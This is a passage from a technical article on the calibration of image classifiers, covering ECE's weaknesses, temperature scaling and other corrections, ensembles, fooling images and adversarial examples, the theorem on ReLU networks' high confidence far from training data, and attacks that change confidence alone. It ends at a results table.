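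These models also responded differently to distribution shift. On ImageNet-V2, a set of newer photographs collected by the original procedure, the ECE of the recent models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. This is because shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which narrows the gap between them in an underconfident model and widens it in an overconfident one. For example, if ConvNeXt is underconfident at every level, its average confidence on ImageNet is about 0.768, which is 0.094 below its accuracy. If accuracy on new images fell by 0.10 and average confidence by only 0.07, the gap would shrink to 0.064, even though the model had become less accurate and its scores had not adapted fully to the harder images.

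A lower ECE under shift is therefore partly luck. The models' underconfidence offsets a certain amount of shift, but a stronger shift could make them overconfident. Some of the recent models did become slightly overconfident, but ConvNeXt remained underconfident even on severely shifted images.

Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence. They name architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation as candidates, but their study included only one trained model of each type on ImageNet. Architecture is unlikely to be the only cause. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) measured the most downloaded ViT in a popular software library. It had the same architecture as the ViT that Hekler and colleagues tested and was also pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, but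 its ECE was 0.094, compared with 0.038 for theirs. The difference probably comes from the training procedure.

Experiments with the training loss support the same conclusion. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained with ordinary log loss and with several alternatives. One alternative combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards a network for spreading its probability over more classes. It halved ECE relative to ordinary log loss on two sets of photographs whose test images showed different subtypes of the same classes. On several datasets, though, methods that improved calibration under shift made it worse on familiar data, as one would expect if they lowered confidence generally.

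The ImageNet pattern also did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of their architectures on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets, the opposite of what the 2021 ImageNet results would suggest. When the researchers corrupted the skin photographs, ECE rose along with error in every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They inferred that the resistance to shift on ImageNet came from the training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, and not from the architectures.

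### What ECE can hide

Nearly all these findings since 2017 rest on ECE, which is only an estimate from a finite test set. Its worst fault is that it depends on the number of bins. Within each bin, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by chance, and ECE counts this difference as miscalibration whether the measured accuracy is too high or too low, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets an ECE above zero.

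The next table shows the approximate ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier on 10,000 test images, if every bin holds the same number of predictions. One column is for confidences all close to 0.8, the other for confidences all close to 0.98.

| Bins | Predictions per bin | ECE at confidence 0.8 | ECE at confidence 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 667 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

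More bins mean fewer predictions in each and so more noise. The noise is also greater for the less accurate classifier, because the outcomes of its predictions vary more. Minderer and colleagues derive this bias exactly for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. If c is the confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected excess is

(1/n) Σₘ Var(c − a within bin m).

For a fixed number of predictions, doubling the number of bins roughly doubles the excess. The researchers found that this can reverse a conclusion. After temperature scaling, ECE either rose or fell with the error rate among their BiT models, depending on the number of bins.

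Too few bins cause the opposite problem, because errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose half the predictions in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have confidence 0.82 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 80% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, although every score in it is off by 0.08. Nixon and colleagues note that bins of equal width are especially prone to this. Networks give most answers very high confidence, so one or two bins at the top often determine almost all of the ECE.

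Bins with equal numbers of predictions reduce the problem but do not remove it. Nixon and colleagues ranked several correction methods by calibration error, varying the number of bins from 10 to 50, and checked how well the rankings agreed. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.37 with equal-width bins and 0.59 with equal-number bins. With either type of bin, a ranking of methods that differ only slightly is therefore not very reliable.

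ECE also ignores every class except the predicted one. When Nixon and colleagues calculated the calibration error separately for each class and averaged the results, an ImageNet network's error rose from 0.067 to 0.224. Some of this increase reflects real differences between classes, but some must be noise, because the ImageNet test set has about 50 images per class, and dividing those among bins leaves only a few in each. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images per class, the error rose only from 0.024 to 0.030.

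Researchers disagree about whether to prefer such class-by-class measures. Nixon and colleagues recommend them, with bins that each hold an equal number of predictions. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, ranked thousands of small networks by different measures and found that ECE generally agreed with the others, including the Brier score and log loss. The class-by-class measure with equal-number bins was the exception, and on a reduced version of ImageNet its ranking ran opposite to some of the others. Tao and colleagues concluded that it may be unreliable. However, agreement among measures is weak evidence when most of them assess only the predicted class's probability and so miss errors in the other probabilities.

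Chidambaram and Ge tested a constant score on a real network by replacing all of their ViT's confidences with its accuracy on a separate set of images. ECE dropped from 0.094 to 0.0018, lower than any standard correction method achieved, but log loss more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45. They argue that papers should always report log loss or the Brier score alongside ECE.

### Which comparisons survive

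These faults matter most when differences in ECE are small. On CIFAR-100, the 110-layer ResNet's ECE was 0.117 higher than LeNet's. With 15 bins and 10,000 test images, sampling noise adds at most about 0.016 to an ECE, however the predictions are distributed. Cancellation could hide some of LeNet's miscalibration but cannot explain the ResNet's. The ResNet's average confidence was far above its accuracy. That difference can be calculated without bins, and ECE can never be smaller than it.

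The 2021 finding that newer families were better calibrated than older ones is also fairly reliable. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins while Guo and colleagues used 15, and the extra noise from using more bins would make the newer models look worse. Minderer and colleagues also found similar relationships between the families when they used log loss or the Brier score and removed the part of each score that accuracy alone predicts.

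Their finding about size within a family is less certain, because it rests on differences of about 0.01. Noise cannot explain why the larger of the two ViT models scored worse, since it would inflate the ECE of the smaller, less accurate model more. But the pattern reversed among the BiT models, so differences this small cannot support a general rule about accuracy and calibration. Any effect of pretraining data on the BiT models was small, and its direction is unclear because the results for the smallest model differ only in the fourth decimal place.

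The underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues reported does not depend on the binning either. The recent models still had the higher calibration error with 25 and 50 bins and with measures that emphasise large gaps between confidence and accuracy, and the reliability diagrams kept their shape. The study's weakness is that it covered only six networks, which is enough to show that accurate models can be underconfident but not to estimate how common this is.

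The trivial constant score of Chidambaram and Ge hardly affects these comparisons, because the networks produced varied scores and nobody had adjusted them to lower ECE. It is a more serious concern for papers that compare correction methods. The results are also limited to the top class, so a doctor could not use them to judge whether the probability of the second most likely disease is accurate.

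### What "miscalibrated" can still mean in 2026

Many modern classifiers still produce miscalibrated raw softmax outputs, but these are no longer necessarily overconfident. A developer also cannot infer a network's calibration from its architecture. Tao and colleagues examined 39,234 convolutional architectures, each trained on three datasets. The architectures' ranking by ECE on CIFAR-10 was almost unrelated to their ranking on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets contain similar photographs. Among the 1,000 most accurate architectures, the ranking on CIFAR-10 was negatively related to the ranking on a reduced version of ImageNet. A network chosen for good calibration on a public benchmark may therefore be no better calibrated than others on a hospital's own scans.

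Pretraining is a better guide to calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks, including mammography, wildlife photography and tissue analysis, and tested them on data from other scanners, places or laboratories. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. In an additional experiment, the researchers traced this advantage to pretraining rather than to the models' greater size. The BiT results are compatible with this finding. Those models were fine-tuned on 1.3 million labelled ImageNet photographs, so extra pretraining data may have added little.

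Foundation models can still be badly calibrated when the shift is severe. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models pretrained on satellite images and reported an ECE of 0.40 for one group when cloud heavily obscured the images. The models were overconfident, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the error essentially unchanged.

In other cases only the scale of the scores is wrong. CLIP and SigLIP, which are models that match images with text, classify a photograph by comparing it with the name of each class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that their raw similarities give all the classes nearly equal probabilities. Suppose the similarity is 0.3 for the right class and 0.2 for each of 999 others. Softmax gives the right class a probability of only 0.001. Multiplying all the similarities by 100 first raises it to 0.957, though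 the predicted class stays the same. Minderer and colleagues had found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, so calling such a model underconfident means little without stating the multiplier.

A claim about a classifier's calibration is most useful when it specifies the trained model, the data and how the scores were produced. Someone who sees a raw score of 0.9 from an unfamiliar image classifier has good reason to doubt it, but needs test results on similar images to know whether to adjust it up or down.

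## Correcting confidence after training

Post-hoc calibration corrects a classifier's scores without retraining it. The developer runs the classifier on labelled examples held out from training and fits a function that turns its raw scores into probabilities that match the outcomes. The developer then freezes this function and applies it to every new prediction. This works on any model that outputs probabilities, and the methods differ mainly in how flexible the fitted function is.

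### Binning and scaling

Histogram binning groups held-out predictions into bins by score, then replaces each score with the fraction of predictions in its bin that were correct.

Isotonic regression fits the bins and their values together. It minimises the squared error on the held-out data while never letting the corrected score fall as the raw score rises. Suppose three groups of equal size, in order of rising confidence, have accuracies of 0.70, 0.66 and 0.80. Because accuracy falls from the first group to the second, the method merges them and gives both a score of 0.68.

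With more than two classes, developers often fit one such correction per class ("toad" or "not toad") and divide the corrected scores by their total so that they sum to one. This can change the model's answers, because a different class may then have the highest score.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead of steps. For two classes, the corrected probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))),

where z is the logit of one class and a and b are fitted numbers. The number a stretches or shrinks the logits, and b shifts them all towards one class. Matrix scaling extends this to K classes by replacing each logit with a weighted sum of all K logits plus an offset, which takes K² + K fitted numbers. Vector scaling gives each class's logit its own multiplier and offset, which takes 2K.

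### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling uses a single number T, the temperature, and divides every logit by it before the softmax:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …]

For a photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the outputs at three temperatures are:

| Temperature | Scaled logits | Softmax outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
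| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

The answer is the same in every row. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, which suits an overconfident model, and a temperature below 1 raises it.

Developers usually choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out data. For the two-class classifier that was 0.998 confident but only 90% accurate, the margins were 6 and the best margin for new examples was about 2.2. The fitted temperature is therefore 6/2.2, or about 2.7, which lowers the confidence to 0.9. Minimising log loss caused the overconfidence in training, but it can correct it here because the held-out data include examples that the classifier gets wrong, which the training data no longer did, and because adjusting a single number is not enough to fit the held-out labels individually.

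In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that the held-out loss is a convex function of 1/T, so any standard optimiser can find the minimum. However, if the model makes no errors on the held-out set, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the correction pushes every confidence towards 1. This can easily happen by chance in a small sample. A model with 97% accuracy has a 22% chance of getting all of 50 held-out cases right. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1.

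Mattei and Loureiro also show that temperature scaling is the only form of matrix scaling that never changes the model's answers. They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether two-class probabilities were calibrated. Temperature scaling also works without the logits, since raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results gives the same probabilities.

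### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with five other corrections on 19 combinations of network and dataset. The table gives the ECE, computed with 15 bins, for five of those combinations. The last two rows are for networks that sort news articles by topic.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
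|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.1653 | 0.0266 | 0.0499 | 0.0126 | 0.0132 | 0.2549 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.0548 | 0.0436 | 0.0477 | 0.0186 | 0.0223 | failed |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.0460 | 0.0058 | 0.0081 | 0.0083 | 0.0088 | 0.0100 |
| 20 News | 0.0802 | 0.0360 | 0.0552 | 0.0411 | 0.0461 | 0.0910 |
| Reuters | 0.0085 | 0.0175 | 0.0115 | 0.0091 | 0.0066 | 0.0158 |

Temperature scaling removed more than 90% of the CIFAR-100 network's ECE with one fitted number. Vector scaling fitted 200 numbers to the same data but learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, so it amounted to a single temperature. The networks' scores were therefore wrong mainly in their overall scale, as expected if training had inflated all the logits together.

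Matrix scaling fits 10,100 parameters for CIFAR-100, but the held-out set had only 5,000 images. It overfitted them, which raised the ECE on new images above its original value and the error rate from 27.8% to 38.8%. For ImageNet, it had about a million parameters to fit and did not converge. Histogram binning had only about 25 held-out ImageNet images per class to set the bins. It also changed many answers, raising the network's error rate from 22.3% to 48.1%.

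Temperature scaling did not help on the Reuters articles. There was little miscalibration to correct, and the small increase in calibration error is well within the noise for a test set of 2,189 articles. Even in 2017, temperature scaling was not the best choice for every dataset. Histogram binning did better on 20 News and on photographs of cars.

### When more flexible corrections help

Matrix scaling failed because it overfit, which better ways of fitting its parameters can limit. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) penalised the extra parameters according to their different roles and reported substantial gains over the usual temperature, vector and matrix scaling.

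The largest comparison so far is *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which covers dozens of methods and nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, most of them using tabular data. It ranks methods by how much they improve proper scores such as the Brier score, so lowering ECE by making the model's predictions worse does not improve a method's rank. Smooth functions did better than binning. On problems with many classes, methods that corrected all classes together clearly outperformed those that treated each class separately. General-purpose learners such as boosted trees were not competitive when used to correct confidence scores.

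The best method also depends on the model and the data. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of the underconfident ConvNeXt from 0.094 to 0.016 on ImageNet, but hardly improved the Swin Transformer. Splines (smooth curves joined from several pieces) and a version of isotonic regression that preserves the classifier's answers did better than temperature scaling for every network they tested on ImageNet. But on four sets of medical images, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable. The flexible methods may have had too little data in some cases, since the breast ultrasound set has only 780 images, but another set has more than 100,000.

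### What a correction leaves unchanged

Scores can become better calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones any better. When Chidambaram and Ge applied temperature scaling to their ViT, ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.026. The Brier score, which also depends on accuracy and discrimination, fell only from 0.227 to 0.220.

Temperature scaling can change which of two answers has the higher confidence when there are three or more classes, but not when there are only two. With three or more, the scaled confidence also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Suppose one photograph has probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and another has 0.69, 0.309 and 0.001. At a temperature of 2, the first confidence drops to 0.55 and the second to 0.59, reversing their order. Such reversals may slightly help or harm discrimination, but the fitting procedure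 is not designed to do either.

A single temperature also can't correct a model that is overconfident on one type of input and underconfident on another, because it either raises all the confidence scores or lowers them all. A developer who knows the types can fit a separate temperature for each, but each fit then has fewer held-out examples.

### Corrected scores under distribution shift

Every correction assumes that future inputs resemble the held-out data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested what happens when they do not in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they fitted the temperature on ordinary photographs, then tested it on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. For predicting clicks on online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the input features with random values.

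They compared temperature scaling with two methods that average many predictions. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, here ten, each trained from a different random starting point. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, with different random parts switched off each time. The table shows the median ECE over the shifted datasets, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the datasets exceeded.

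| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

On the distorted photographs, temperature scaling was better than no correction but left large errors. The ensembles were much better than temperature scaling under strong shift. On the advertisements, temperature scaling was worse than no correction. The ensemble didn't reduce ECE there either, although it had a better Brier score than the single network.

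Under shift, correction can make the error in a model's confidence smaller or larger. The overconfident two-class model had a raw confidence of 0.998, which the fitted temperature lowered to 0.9. If shift reduces its accuracy to 0.75 without changing its margins, the corrected score is too high by 0.15, but the raw score would have been too high by 0.248. For an underconfident model with a raw confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9, correction raises the confidence to 0.9. If this model's accuracy also falls to 0.75, the corrected score is again too high by 0.15, but the raw score would have been too high by only 0.05.

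This matches what Hekler and colleagues found in recent models. Correction still helped the older ResNet and ViT on shifted photographs. For EVA, one of the underconfident models, temperature scaling increased ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of image corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. Correction helped ConvNeXt on newly collected photographs but not on the much harder ones that an earlier network had misclassified. A developer who corrects an underconfident model therefore loses some of the protection against shift that its underconfidence happened to provide.

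ECE and log loss can also lead to different conclusions about whether a correction still works. In the satellite image tests of *Beyond Accuracy*, temperature scaling worsened ECE but still improved log loss under the two heaviest levels of cloud.

Developers could fit the correction on data from the new setting, but they often have no labels for it. Roschewitz and colleagues tested an alternative that needs no such labels on realistic shifts such as new hospital scanners. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-out data, about one for every ten ordinary images. Temperature scaling fitted on this mixture improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks and did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shift. On several tasks, this again worsened calibration on familiar data. No such adjustment guarantees a correct score on an arbitrary input,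 especially one that someone has constructed to cause an error.

### Changing the training instead

Some methods try to prevent miscalibration during training. Label smoothing does so by lowering the target for the true class. Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies confidently. If p is the probability of the true class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ ln p,

where γ is often 3. An example with p = 0.9 then counts for only a thousandth of its ordinary log loss, so the network gains little from raising its margins further. But focal loss is not a proper loss. For inputs that belong to class A 70% of the time, it is lowest when the model gives class A a probability of about 0.56. Like label smoothing, it can therefore cause underconfidence.

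A third approach adds a penalty for miscalibration to the ordinary loss. ECE itself can't serve as this penalty because a small change in a score usually leaves it in the same bin, which gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues solved this in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021) by letting each prediction belong partly to several bins. They also designed a penalty for being certain when wrong or uncertain when right. On CIFAR-100, their approach gave an ECE 70% lower than ordinary training followed by temperature scaling, with a 0.7% relative decrease in accuracy. They concluded that training for calibration was better than correcting afterwards, including under distribution shift.

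More recent results give less support to that conclusion. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) compared eight training methods on image, text and tabular data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the methods differed in ECE by 0.022 to 0.063 before temperature scaling and by only 0.005 to 0.011 after it. The next table shows the log loss of a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

| Training method | Before temperature scaling | After temperature scaling |
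|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 0.878 | 0.849 |
| Label smoothing | 0.897 | 0.895 |
| Focal loss | 0.846 | 0.845 |
| Certainty penalty of Karandikar and colleagues | 0.876 | 0.848 |
| Neighbourhood smoothing | 0.803 | 0.794 |

After temperature scaling, focal loss and the certainty penalty were no better than ordinary training here, given that results for most methods varied by about 0.02 between training runs. Label smoothing was worse. Focal loss did keep an advantage on a wider network, with a log loss of 0.768 compared with 0.807.

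Neighbourhood smoothing, Horowitz and Gal's own method, penalises the network for giving different probabilities to training examples that it represents similarly. After temperature scaling, it had the lowest log loss in seven of eight image and tabular tests, though its gains outside images were small. It also improved how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones in all five image tests. A change in training can therefore improve scores in ways that relabelling them cannot, but the common training methods mostly adjust the scale of the scores, which temperature scaling does with less computation.

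Roschewitz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion under realistic shift. After they corrected the scores, neither label smoothing, entropy regularisation nor focal loss consistently beat ordinary log loss. They did not test the penalties of Karandikar and colleagues, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the best uncorrected scores under shift, which is relevant to developers who cannot hold out labelled data for the correction.

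Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, have held up better. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, the average is 0.78, so confidence falls on inputs where the networks disagree. Temperature scaling adjusts the scores of a single network, so it can't use this disagreement. Ovadia and colleagues found that single networks with twice as many filters did not match the ensembles under shift, so the benefit did not come from size alone. They also found that five networks gave most of the benefit. In the tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, ensembles of three fine-tuned foundation models had the best calibration overall. However, an ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

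Developers can combine scaling with averaging, but the order matters. Roschewitz and colleagues got better calibration on shifted data by scaling each network before averaging, and often better calibration on familiar data by scaling the average instead. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that scaling beforehand can also change the ensemble's answer, because it changes how much each network contributes to the average.

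## High confidence on inputs made to fool a network

A classifier that is well calibrated on ordinary data can still give a wrong answer with almost complete confidence if someone designed the input to fool it. The two main types of such input are adversarial examples and fooling images. An adversarial example is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, with small deliberate changes that make the network get it wrong. People usually cannot see the changes, so someone who checks the input will probably miss them. A fooling image looks like static or an abstract pattern to people, who can therefore catch it by looking, but a network assigns it to a class with high confidence.

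The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A network correctly classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the network then classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A user who accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence would have rejected the right answer and accepted the wrong one.

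### Evolved fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) introduced fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They tested LeNet, which was trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and misclassified 0.94% of its test digits, and AlexNet, which sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and misclassified 42.6% of them. Their program altered images at random, ran the network on each result, and kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class.

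The program built images either by changing pixels independently, which produced something like television static, or by using mathematical functions that produce patterns with symmetries and repeated shapes. The researchers had hoped the patterned images would be recognisable, because visitors to a website called PicBreeder had used similar functions to breed pictures of recognisable objects, choosing the best ones by eye. But when the program used the network's score to choose instead, the results were mostly unrecognisable.

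| Network | Type of image | Rounds of selection | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Patterned | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Patterned | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet was harder to fool with static, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes the program still found static images that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. The median confidence for patterned images was similar to AlexNet's median for natural photographs. A confidence threshold that accepted most photographs would therefore have accepted many of the patterned images too.

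The patterned images often contained some feature of the class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many images repeated one element, and erasing some of the copies usually lowered confidence a little. This suggests that the network relied on local features and made little use of how they fit together into an object.

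Scores were lowest for dogs and cats, which make up an unusually large share of ImageNet's classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network was trained on more images of dogs and cats, so it may have learned them better. Alternatively, an image with spaniel-like features may raise the logits of several breeds at once, and softmax then splits the probability among them.

### Other networks and retraining

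A second network could expose fooling images if each network had different weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by giving images evolved on one network to another that differed only in its random starting weights. The two ImageNet networks gave the same answer for 64% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident in that answer for only 6%. The two digit networks gave the same answer for 46% of the images, and both were at least 99% confident in it for 27%. Agreement was lower between networks with different designs. AlexNet gave the same answer as GoogLeNet, a more accurate network, for 21% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet.

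Checking a second network would thus have caught many of these images, but the program could also evolve images against several networks at once. The researchers ran the search against the average confidence of three networks with different designs. After 4,000 rounds, it had found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Averaging several networks usually improves calibration under ordinary distribution shift, but here it gave only partial protection.

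Retraining had mixed results. The researchers added a "fooling image" class, trained another network on the enlarged dataset, and evolved new images against it. This did not help for the digits. After 15 repetitions, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the program still found new ones that scored 99.99% confidence.

On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the network's median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network also recognised 45 of 70 PicBreeder pictures as artificial, although it had not been trained on pictures like them. It had apparently learned what this type of pattern looks like in general. The success is therefore narrower than it appears, because the new images came from the same kind of pattern generator as the evolved images used in retraining.

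Fooling images also work on networks newer than those of 2014. *SPOOF* (2025) describes a simple search that changes very few pixels, so the image stays almost empty, yet several classifiers assigned such images to a class with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues had found it hard to reach high scores on ImageNet by changing pixels directly. The newer result suggests that this difficulty came partly from their search method.

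### Why confidence rises far from the training data

Nguyen and colleagues explain their results by how a classifier divides the space of possible inputs. It learns boundaries between the classes and assigns to each class everything on its side of the boundary, including vast areas with no training examples. An image deep inside such an area can score higher than any real member of the class.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a precise version of this for most common image classifiers of the time. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

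A linear classifier with two classes shows why this matters. Suppose it distinguishes dogs from cats by weight alone, and the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "cat" is

margin = 0.5 × (weight in kg) − 3.

| Weight | Margin | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 2 | dog | 0.881 |
| 20 kg | 7 | dog | 0.999 |
| 5,000 kg | 2,497 | dog | 1.000 |

A classifier that separates dogs from a lighter animal by weight gives an elephant a higher confidence of being a dog than it gives any dog. Confidence rises with the margin, which is the input's distance from the boundary between the two classes. This distance has no upper limit, and the formula doesn't account for how much dogs actually weigh.

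A ReLU network can bend this line, but only a finite number of times. For instance, it could make the margin fall by 1 for each kilogram above 80 kg. The margin would then reach zero at 117 kg, where the classifier rightly gives the two classes equal confidence. But the line continues downwards, so at 5,000 kg the margin is −4,883 and the classifier labels the elephant a cat with a confidence of almost 1. Adding another bend would only move the problem to higher weights, unless the last stretch of the line was exactly flat.

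The general proof follows the same steps. Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each one is convex, the path eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate. If k is the class whose logit rises fastest, then

confidence = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(cⱼ − αdⱼ)],

where the sum runs over all other classes j, dⱼ is the amount by which the logit of k rises faster than that of j, and cⱼ is a constant. Every dⱼ is positive, so each term in the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, and the confidence approaches 1.

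The theorem holds for almost every starting direction. It assumes that no two classes have logits that change in exactly the same way within a region, which corresponds to ruling out the flat line. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that ordinary training would produce a network that violates this assumption.

Temperature scaling cannot remove this effect. At a temperature of 2.7, the elephant's margin of 2,497 drops to about 925, and the confidence is still 1 to hundreds of decimal places. At a higher temperature, an input has to lie further out to get the same confidence. Rejecting answers below a confidence threshold does not help either, since these inputs have the highest scores and raising the threshold would reject ordinary correct answers first.

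The problem depends on the form of the network. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, which compute their logits from the distance between the input and each training example. When the input is far from all the examples, the logits approach zero and every class gets nearly the same probability. When they wrote, it was an open problem whether any type of neural network could guarantee the same behaviour.

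### What the theorem means for images

The theorem requires input values that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so it does not directly apply to images. It therefore cannot fully explain the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, which had valid pixel values.

Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains within the valid range for pixel values. They took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1. They then lowered any value above the valid maximum to that maximum. At a factor of 8.1, this leaves almost 90% of the values at the maximum, so the images are nearly white with coloured specks. The network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of these images. For networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers and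 CIFAR-100, the proportion was between 98.7% and 99.9%.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Nguyen and colleagues had suggested using a different type of model that also estimates how probable the input is. Users could then discount its answer when the input looked unlike the training data. But by 2018, other researchers had reported that such models can assign high probability to images from different datasets. Hein and colleagues therefore chose to change how the classifier is trained instead.

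Half of each training batch was ordinary labelled images, and the other half was noise images, on which the network was trained to give every class equal probability. In a stronger version, the training procedure searched near each noise image for the variant that the network classified with the highest confidence, and trained the network on that variant instead. The table shows the mean confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

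| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.100. The stronger version came close to this even on noise that had been altered to raise confidence, while plain noise training almost completely failed to keep confidence low on such noise. Neither version reduced accuracy. The error rate was 8.9% with ordinary training and 8.4% with the stronger version.

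The remedy worked best on images like those used in training. It did not help with the CIFAR-100 photographs, which show real objects that belong to none of the ten classes. Adversarial examples got a lower mean confidence, but not low enough to distinguish them from ordinary test images. In a random pair of one ordinary image and one adversarial example, the ordinary image had the higher confidence only 51% of the time, hardly better than chance. The figure was 78% for the network trained on house numbers and 27% for the one trained on CIFAR-100, where the adversarial examples usually scored higher.

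The theorem still applies to the retrained networks, since they have the same form. The factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. With values cut back to the valid range, the share of noise images with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on CIFAR-100, but was still 50% on house numbers.

### Attacks that change the confidence and leave the answer alone

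An attacker can mislead a user by changing only a classifier's confidence and leaving its answer the same. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied small changes to images that have this effect. They tested four aims: to lower confidence, to raise it, to lower it on right answers while raising it on wrong ones, and to make it random. The next table gives the results on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 0.881 and a ViT with an accuracy of 0.935. Both accuracies stayed the same under attack.

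| Aim of the attack | ResNet confidence | ResNet ECE | ViT confidence | ViT ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.882 | 0.064 |
| Lower | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.404 | 0.572 |
| Raise | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.974 | 0.043 |
| Lower if right, raise if wrong | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.616 |
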